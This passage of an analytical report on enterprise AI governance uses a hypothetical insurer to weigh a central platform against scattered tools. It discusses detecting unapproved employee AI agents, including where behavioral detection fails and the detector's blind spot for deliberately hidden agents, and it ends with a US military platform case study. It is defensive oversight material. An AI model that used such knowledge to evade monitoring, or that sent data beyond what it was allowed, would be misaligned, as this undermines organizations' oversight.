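Suppose Tarn instead spreads the data evenly over ten separate tools, each less well protected, with a 3% chance of exposing its 10 units. The expected loss is 10 × 0.03 × 10 = 3 units, more than the platform's. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, against 2% for the platform. But if the tools fail independently, the chance that half or more of the data leaks in one year is about 1 in 185,000, and the chance of losing everything is practically zero.

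Independence is the weak assumption, as the Copilot and LiteLLM cases suggest. Suppose all ten tools run on one supplier's model service, and that service has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that exposes everything. Each tool's total risk is still 3%, but one percentage point of it now comes from the supplier. The expected loss stays at 3 units, and the chance of losing everything rises to 1%. If the supplier accounted for all of each tool's risk, the ten tools would do worse than the single platform on every measure:

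| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Chance of any breach | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 2 units | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent tools | 3 units | 26% | Practically 0% |
| Ten tools, a third of the risk from a shared supplier | 3 units | 19% | 1% |
| Ten tools, all of the risk from a shared supplier | 3 units | 3% | 3% |

The best choice depends partly on how harm grows with the size of a breach. If losing more than 30 units would put Tarn out of business, its yearly chance of ruin would be 1 in 50 with the platform and about 1 in 6,800 with ten independent tools. A company in that position might sensibly choose the separate tools and accept more frequent breaches. But every breach also brings costs that hardly depend on its size, such as lawyers and an investigation. If these equal 5 units per breach, the total expected yearly cost is 2.1 units for the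 platform and 4.5 for the separate tools.

The comparison also depends on the platform being better protected than the tools. If a large store of data attracts more attackers and raises the platform's yearly risk from 2% to 4%, its expected loss becomes 4 units, and the independent tools do better on that measure as well. This is a realistic worry, because McKinsey's prominence helped put it on CodeWall's list.

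### Keeping a central failure small

Tarn can keep the platform and still reduce the size of a breach, for example by deleting stored conversations sooner. If Lilli's 46.5 million messages had built up evenly over two years, a 30-day limit would have left about 1.9 million, or 4%, in the database.

Deleting records early also destroys evidence. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic might no longer have had the transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Some logs must be kept longer by law; for example, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems' logs to be kept for six months. Tarn could delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep a short entry for a year, recording who asked, when, and about which customer's file. An investigator could then still list the affected customers but could not check what a summary had left out.

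Another way is to divide the storage. McKinsey stored its files separately, which is apparently why the intruder, who used an agent, got only their names. Tarn could keep each unit's conversations in a separate store with its own encryption key, so that a stolen key for claims would not open the personnel department's records. Suppose the platform in the example had ten such stores, and three-quarters of breaches stayed within one, while in the rest the intruder obtained an administrator's access to all ten. The expected loss would fall from 2 units to 0.02 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100) = 0.65, and the chance of losing everything would fall to 0.5%. Wharton's advice to keep versions of system prompts and check them for unauthorized changes would help Tarn against an intruder who alters prompts instead of stealing data.

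A company can also keep its records separate from the AI vendor's. Some customers already ask vendors to store nothing, but this makes misuse harder to detect. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that checking requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking ones.

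Under Anthropic's system, which entered public beta in November 2026, conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for suspicious patterns across the conversations, which neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, so a security team can copy them into its other systems without spreading customers' files further. A breach of Anthropic's stored data would expose much less about Tarn. But Tarn would still have to protect the store in its own cloud, and McKinsey's chat archive was also a database for the company's own platform.

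A fallback tool, meaning a second approved assistant that staff can switch to, limits the disruption when the first one fails. If Tarn had to turn off its platform on a Monday morning without a fallback, customers would still be calling, and some handlers would use their own phones instead. Whoever had to decide whether to turn it off would know this and might wait too long. The fallback should come from a different supplier and run on a different model, or the same fault could disable both tools. The claims team could test it on the 100 closed files in advance. Because a second tool also gives attackers another way in, Tarn could keep customer data off it and disable its accounts until they are needed. Tarn could also practice the switch once or twice a year.

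## AI agents that employees set up themselves

So far, Tarn Mutual's claims handler has pasted files into AI tools and read the answers. Suppose the handler now installs an AI agent on the company laptop and asks it to summarize new claims letters every Friday. The agent writes a small script, schedules it and connects it to the claims mailbox, and the handler approves each step without looking closely. Six months later the handler moves to sales, but the script still runs every Friday and sends customers' letters to a model vendor that Tarn has no contract with.

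### Why agents strain every arrangement

The agent works with the handler's permissions. Many agents reach other programs and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent an ability, such as searching a mailbox. A server running on the handler's laptop can do whatever the handler's account can do. Tarn's mail system would record only that the handler opened 200 letters.

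*Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a survey of 2,800 security staff in ten countries. Palo Alto Networks, which conducted the survey, sells security software. In 53% of organizations, logs recorded agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token, and two in five organizations could not reconstruct what an agent had done. After an incident, investigators would first have to work out which actions a person took and which an agent took.

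A central gateway gives only partial oversight of these agents. It can record an agent's requests to a model if the agent uses the gateway, but the agent acts on the employee's laptop. A log like PayPal's, which leaves out the text of requests, would not show that the agent had overwritten a spreadsheet. Local review also becomes less effective, because a colleague can catch a bad summary before using it, but an agent may send an email before anyone has checked it.

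A federated deployment depends on its register, but the handler may never think to register the Friday script. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, points out that an agent may arrive as a plugin, a feature someone turns on in existing software, or a quick script that gains access to several systems.

Most of the evidence for agents on employees' machines comes from software developers. In *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), the security vendor Snyk reports that 50.8% of the environments it scanned had at least one MCP server and 43% had two or more AI coding tools. One in seven developers with an MCP server had a security problem in the setup. The interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, which ended in April 2026, found no unapproved use of agents at the 27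 Australian operators, but the interviewees were mostly managers, who might not know. Some of them did report that administrators with elevated permissions used unapproved AI, and an agent installed by such an administrator would have the same permissions.

### A model of tools that make tools

In older forms of shadow IT, an employee has to find and obtain each tool, so the number of tools levels off once everyone who wants them has them. Canale and Soulis argue that agents change this because building a small tool now costs almost nothing, and some of the tools that agents build can build further tools. On cost, they cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with AI coding agents.

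Their model counts unapproved "artifacts", meaning the scripts, automations and connections that agents leave behind:

artifacts next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × artifacts this month + *ρ* × *A*

- *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent.
- *ρ* is the number of artifacts each of them creates in a month.
- *δ* is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, because the organization retires them or people abandon them.
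- *φ* is the share of artifacts that are agentic themselves, such as a script that calls a model and acts on the answer.
- *σ* is the number of new artifacts that each agentic one creates in a month without a person's involvement.

The threshold is where *σφ* equals *δ*. Below it, the number of artifacts settles at *ρA* ÷ (*δ* − *σφ*). Above it, the number grows exponentially because agents create artifacts faster than the organization removes them.

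Suppose 100 people at Tarn use unapproved agents and each creates one artifact every two months (*ρ* = 0.5), which makes 50 a month. One artifact in five is agentic (*φ* = 0.2), and each of those creates another every two months (*σ* = 0.5). *σφ* is therefore 0.1, so every 100 artifacts produce ten more each month without anyone asking. The table compares two cases, with different retirement rates, to the older kind of shadow IT, in which the same 100 people acquire five tools a month. All three cases start from zero.

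| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older shadow IT, 5% retired each month | 46 | 71 | 95 | 100 |
| Agents, 15% retired each month | 460 | 710 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Agents, 5% retired each month | 800 | 2,200 | 17,700 | No limit |

It is hard for an organization to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. After three months, Tarn would have 143 artifacts in the second case and 158 in the third, so it could not yet tell from the totals which case it was in. It would have to find out how many artifacts came from other artifacts.

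Canale and Soulis stress that their model is not a measurement. Exponential growth above the threshold follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as people's attention, computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. They don't claim that any organization is above the threshold, and they know of no measurement of *σ*.

*σ* could be close to zero. The Friday script calls an AI model, but it does not write other scripts. If *σ* were zero and Tarn retired 5% of its artifacts a month, their number would settle at 1,000, still ten times the older level. So the tenfold increase can happen without tools that create other tools, as long as tools are easy to build, for which there is some evidence. The growth model also counts a harmless script that renames files the same as one that reads customers' mail.

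An organization can influence every term. Good approved tools lower *A*, tighter permissions lower *ρ* and *σ*, and a rule against unattended automations lowers *φ*. It has to find the artifacts before it can deliberately raise *δ*.

### How many agents, and who keeps a list

Estimates of how many agents a company runs vary widely, probably because they count different things. Jitterbit (2026), an automation software vendor, reports an average of 28 per organization, with 40 expected by the end of the year. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports 79 agent identities for every human, which would be 79,000 at a company with 1,000 employees. Jitterbit surveyed IT decision-makers, who probably counted the projects they knew about. Palo Alto Networks' figure is for identities, and one agent may use many of them.

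The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 by 2028, which is more than a twentyfold increase every year. Companies themselves expect 85% growth over twelve months, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*. At that rate, 15 agents would become about 95 in three years. Gartner's forecast could come true only if most agents came from outside the projects that companies plan.

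Few organizations have a complete register of their AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the vendor Strata, found that 21% kept a real-time register and 32% kept one that was not updated in real time. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, and 8% had none. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

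A register can be incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, a vendor that helped write the questions. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year, so at least half must have given both answers. They were not necessarily overconfident, since an organization finds unknown agents only if it looks for them. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, which suggests that *δ* depends mostly on people abandoning their tools.

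Canale and Soulis also cite a Snyk finding that security programs have visibility into about a third of their organization's AI. This is weak evidence about AI on employees' laptops, because Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on scans of its customers' code repositories. The third is roughly the share that a list of AI models would cover, leaving out the frameworks, datasets and tools around them.

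### Finding an agent on a laptop

Canale and Soulis built an open-source program, Agent Detector, that looks for agents on company-managed Windows computers. It is meant to run every hour, and each scan takes about a sixth of a second. It checks which programs are running, which services they contact, and what people have installed, but it never reads prompts or the contents of files.

Ordinary software can look much like an agent. Both an agent and a program that installs software updates hold a connection to a remote service and run commands. For any agent, one can write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioral twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detection rule based only on behavior cannot tell the two apart, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

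To test this, they ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents (such as a standalone MCP server) and 9 harmless workloads, five times each on one workstation. The synthetic agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so they sent no data and cost nothing. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioral twins, and most of the others were routine developer tasks. The table counts what each method flagged in at least three of the five runs.

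| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior, for certain kinds of program | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior, for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Searching by name found commercial tools on the same computer but none of the agents, because they were home-made scripts. Agent Detector also found all three AI components.

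The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works. It caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five. Canale and Soulis had also corrected earlier versions after seeing them fail on some of the same cases, so those cases were no longer a fair test. Nine harmless workloads are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless workload in five would still make no mistakes on nine of them about 13% of the time.

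The scans also came seconds after each agent started, when it was easiest to see. In a separate test, Agent Detector scanned at 40 random moments while an agent worked on and off, and reported it 15 times. If every hourly scan had the same chance of detecting the agent, three hours of such use would be detected at least once about 76% of the time. Tarn would probably notice a handler who used that agent every day, but could easily miss one who used it once. Some agents would be harder to identify than this one, and the detector is not designed to catch people who deliberately hide what they run. Canale and Soulis propose a field study on real laptops next.

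### Telling the user or blocking the tool

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tools it found, links to the company's AI policy and gives a contact address. It does not stop the agent. The user has to tick a box to close the window, and the company gets a record of this. The notice returns at every scan until the agent is gone, so ticking the box does not grant permission to use the agent.

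Canale and Soulis give three reasons for building a detector that doesn't block agents itself. Blocking pushes people toward personal devices and other places where the company sees even less. Most people who install agents mean well and may not know the policy. Companies also already have software that can block programs, and a detector can supply it with evidence.

The first reason may be weaker for agents than for chatbots. The handler can easily ask a chatbot a question on a private phone, but an agent is useful because it can reach the claims mailbox and the files on the laptop. To use it elsewhere, the handler would have to move the files too. A block would therefore probably stop more agent use than chatbot use, but anyone who got around it could take a lot of customer data with them. The "bring your own AI" model that Canale and Soulis cite cannot answer this question, because the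 ban in that model comes without technical controls.

Older research on shadow IT gives some support to the second reason, but nobody has tested whether this notice changes what people do. The detector can run silently, so Tarn could run it that way for a month, then show the notice on half of the laptops and, after another month, compare the number of unapproved agents in the two groups.

Canale and Soulis note that hourly monitoring findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. French law requires employers to inform staff before collecting such information, and employers with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

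A notice also comes too late to prevent some harms, since an agent that can delete records may do so before the next scan. In the survey for Token Security, 38% of respondents said an agent needed a person's approval for actions beyond its scope, 24% said such actions had to be logged, and only 11% said they were blocked automatically.

Supporters of a central platform would probably keep the detector but block unapproved agents. They would instead offer company agents that run on company servers, each with its own identity so that the log distinguishes the agent's actions from those of the person directing it. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, organizations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials. A central team that had issued the agent's credentials should be able to do it faster.

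Only 12% of the nearly 1,900 IT leaders surveyed by the software vendor OutSystems had a central platform to manage the spread of agents, according to its report *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise*. The median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies don't fully trust any one vendor, according to VentureBeat research reported in Plumb (2026), *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*.

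The head of claims would prefer the notice to the block, and would also want to see the list of tools. The department knows that the Friday script saves a day's work and that another script has been useless since March. But it has nobody who can judge what an MCP server can access, and it may assume that someone else is checking. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that sells monitoring software. In the survey, 38% said their organization had no clear owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said the main difficulty was that a different team was responsible.

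A federated organization could use the notice to fill its register. The handler could enter the tool's owner and the data it reaches in the window, and the head of claims could confirm the entry within two weeks. The center would block any tool that nobody claimed, and would immediately suspend one that sent customer data to a vendor without a contract. If each entry also expired when its owner changed jobs, the Friday script would come up for review when the handler moved to sales.

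Reviewing 1,000 artifacts at ten minutes each would take one person about a month. Tarn could shorten the list by registering only tools that run unattended or reach shared data. Handlers would then not need to register a script that only renames their own files.

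## How the US military moved from several AI tools to one platform

In about two years, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has tried most of the arrangements open to Tarn Mutual. Two of its services ran their own chatbots, and one then blocked the other's from its network. The department now wants about three million troops, civilian staff and contractors on one platform. Public accounts make it fairly clear who made each decision, but much less clear whether oversight improved.

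### Two services build their own

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT on the military's unclassified network in June 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so they would not put sensitive data into unauthorized ones. It was also a stopgap while commercial tools went through the military's security checks, and the laboratory's chief information officer called it "a critical bridge" in the launch announcement. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months. By the time it closed, 700,000 people across the whole department had used it.

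The Air Force had formally authorized NIPRGPT, so it was never shadow IT. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that the system logged and audited all interactions. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which serves the whole Department of Defense, watched for threats and responded to incidents. A central agency therefore helped oversee a tool that one service ran, much as Tarn's security team oversees the claims summarizer. The Air Force prohibited users from entering personal or health data but described no filter to stop them, and it left them to check whether the answers were true.

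The Army started work on CamoGPT in 2024. It draws on the Army's own doctrine and training materials, and thousands of people reportedly use it every day. In DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*, an Army spokesperson says the experimental tool "gained traction in the absence of an enterprise AI platform". This fits older research that traces shadow IT to shortcomings in official systems, except that here there was no official system.

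### The Army blocks the Air Force's tool

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT and some other early government chatbots from its networks. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, thought NIPRGPT had been great for training but was not comfortable with its security, especially for personal information and sensitive contract data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*. The Air Force reached the opposite conclusion about the same tool, and could point to its authorization, tests by a team of friendly attackers and a rule against entering personal data.

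They could have compared notes in the department's Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports this gap, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Air Force officials told GAO that during the gap they had trouble getting other parts of the department to share their practices. It is unclear whether a meeting would have changed the Army's mind.

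The Army opened its own tool, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, in May 2025, and by January 2026 it offered more than 23 commercial models. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, people could use it free for 30 days and then had to ask their organization for a paid subscription. That gave each organization a say in who kept access. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later endorsed the Workspace for joint headquarters worldwide, so it began to spread beyond the Army, as NIPRGPT had spread beyond its own service.

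Garciga also had to deal with AI that the Army had not chosen. Suppliers such as Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each adding generative features in a different way to software the Army already used, and the Army was changing its contracts to protect its data. Garciga expected to miss some of these features.

### One platform for everybody

The department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. Staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told everyone to log in and use AI every day. By early February 2026, five of the six military services had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out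 of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and the Navy called it "mandated".

The platform had 1.1 million users by then. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million, compared with 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That comparison overstates GenAI.mil's growth, because 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. The 80,000 may count only regular users, or it may be an old figure, since it matches the number who tried NIPRGPT in its first three months. Compared with the 700,000 NIPRGPT users, the number of users roughly doubled.

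The latest user counts also disagree. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior official as saying on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a larger number for a single week. The total cannot be smaller than the count for one week, so the two officials must have counted differently or used data from different dates. The 1.7 million figure is probably out of date, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had already reported nearly that many at the start of July.

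Adding models took longer than adding users. The department announced ChatGPT for the platform on February 9, and in June OpenAI expected it to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on August 31 along with Grok, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Both are cleared for sensitive unclassified information. Three million people waited almost seven months for a second model, though supporters of a central platform would say this testing is the reason to have one.

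The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude to the platform, but it is missing because of one high-level dispute. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and in late August a federal judge ruled the label illegal. NIPRGPT had reportedly included Claude. When each service ran its own tool, a dispute with one supplier could have left a substitute available in some services, but a central list applies to everyone on the platform.

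### What closing NIPRGPT cost

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026. After GenAI.mil appeared, it moved the date up to December 31, 2025, which gave users about three weeks. According to a staff memo described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and their uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. Anyone with important content only in NIPRGPT had to export or rebuild it, and the Air Force had not provided a tool for this. The Air Force acknowledged in the memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

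Nobody has published an estimate of the lost work. If one user in ten (an invented share) had spent an hour rescuing material, the total would be 70,000 hours, or about 35 years of one person's work. Finished memos and slides should have been safe in the Air Force's official repositories. People lost what they had built around the tool, such as a workspace full of regulations that an officer queried every week.

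The closure could also have deprived investigators of evidence. The memo did not make clear what would happen to the stored data, and an Air Force spokesperson said only that the service would follow its records policies while it finished a plan. If the logs are gone, someone who learns this year of a leak from 2025 cannot look up what the user typed. If Tarn ever moved the claims summarizer's users to a central tool, it could avoid both losses by copying their files first and keeping the old log.

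### What stayed separate

The Army kept CamoGPT but now uses it as a research platform for testing AI agents before moving them into ordinary use. CamoGPT also offers Army-specific data that the general models on GenAI.mil lack. The Army kept its Workspace too, so its staff can use all three services, which the Army describes as complementary.

The Coast Guard, the sixth service, is developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the Secretary of Defense's order to use GenAI.mil does not bind it in the same way. However, its staff can reportedly open the platform on their work devices.

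Among the outcomes researchers found for discovered shadow systems, NIPRGPT comes closest to "replaced", since it did general work that a commercial chatbot could take over. CamoGPT was kept where it did something the platform did not, which is closest to "kept, run by the unit". A claims summarizer trained on Tarn's past claims would similarly be more likely to be kept than one that any general assistant could match.

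### Who held the decisions

On Weill and Ross's matrix, with the services as the units, the three stages look roughly like this:

| Decision | June 2024 to March 2025 | April to November 2025 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Business monarchy | Business monarchy | Business monarchy |
| AI architecture | Feudal | Feudal | IT monarchy |
| AI infrastructure | Feudal | Feudal | IT monarchy |
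| AI application needs | Anarchy | Feudal | Business monarchy for the tool, anarchy for its uses |
| AI investment | Feudal | Mostly feudal | Business or IT monarchy |

The top row never changed, because the department's leaders had set ethical principles for AI in 2020, before any of these tools existed. Each service approved its own tool, so architecture was feudal, but only within department-wide security standards. The investment row is the least certain. Department leaders signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025, but it is unclear from public accounts who set the budgets.

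Authority over application needs shifted the most. At first, soldiers could choose NIPRGPT, CamoGPT or neither. The Army's block moved that decision to the service, and Hegseth's order moved it to the top of the department. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok gave staff a choice of models, but the department still decides which models are available.

Staff still largely decide how they use the platform. They had created 100,000 AI agents on it by April 2026, and the Department of War (2026) counted hundreds of thousands by the end of June. The department's list of AI uses had 378 entries in February, though officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher. Such a list cannot keep track of agents that staff create by the thousand, even if they all run on the approved platform.

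### Incidents that nobody has published

The closest thing to an audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, which covers the department's AI in general. Officials described their approach to responsible AI as federated. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. The Pentagon has centralized the everyday tool but left much of the work on safeguards to its components, while Tarn lets its units choose tools and centralizes the records.

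The central part of that arrangement is short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions for responsible AI, and that officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

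GAO also asked ten components about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, and the survey ended in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil existed.

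There is even less evidence on the platform itself. As of June 2026, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or quality assessments for GenAI.mil, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. There seems to be no public audit of GenAI.mil like the inspector general's review of the chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs. There is also no public baseline from the earlier period, because the Air Force treated the details of NIPRGPT's incident response as restricted information.

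The case is good evidence of how local tools arise and what happens to them, but it cannot show whether one platform catches more problems than several. NIPRGPT already had logs and central monitoring, so GenAI.mil may have added less oversight than the change of platform suggests. The user counts also do not measure how many people still paste work into private chatbots.

Incident totals would help compare the two platforms only if the Pentagon also disclosed how the leaks were found. For example, if it reported 70 leaks among NIPRGPT's 700,000 users and 340 among GenAI.mil's 1.7 million (both leak counts are invented), the rate would have doubled from one leak per 10,000 users to two. Better detection could explain the increase if sensors had caught most of the later leaks and outsiders most of the earlier ones. If outsiders had found most of the leaks in both periods, the new platform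 would look worse.
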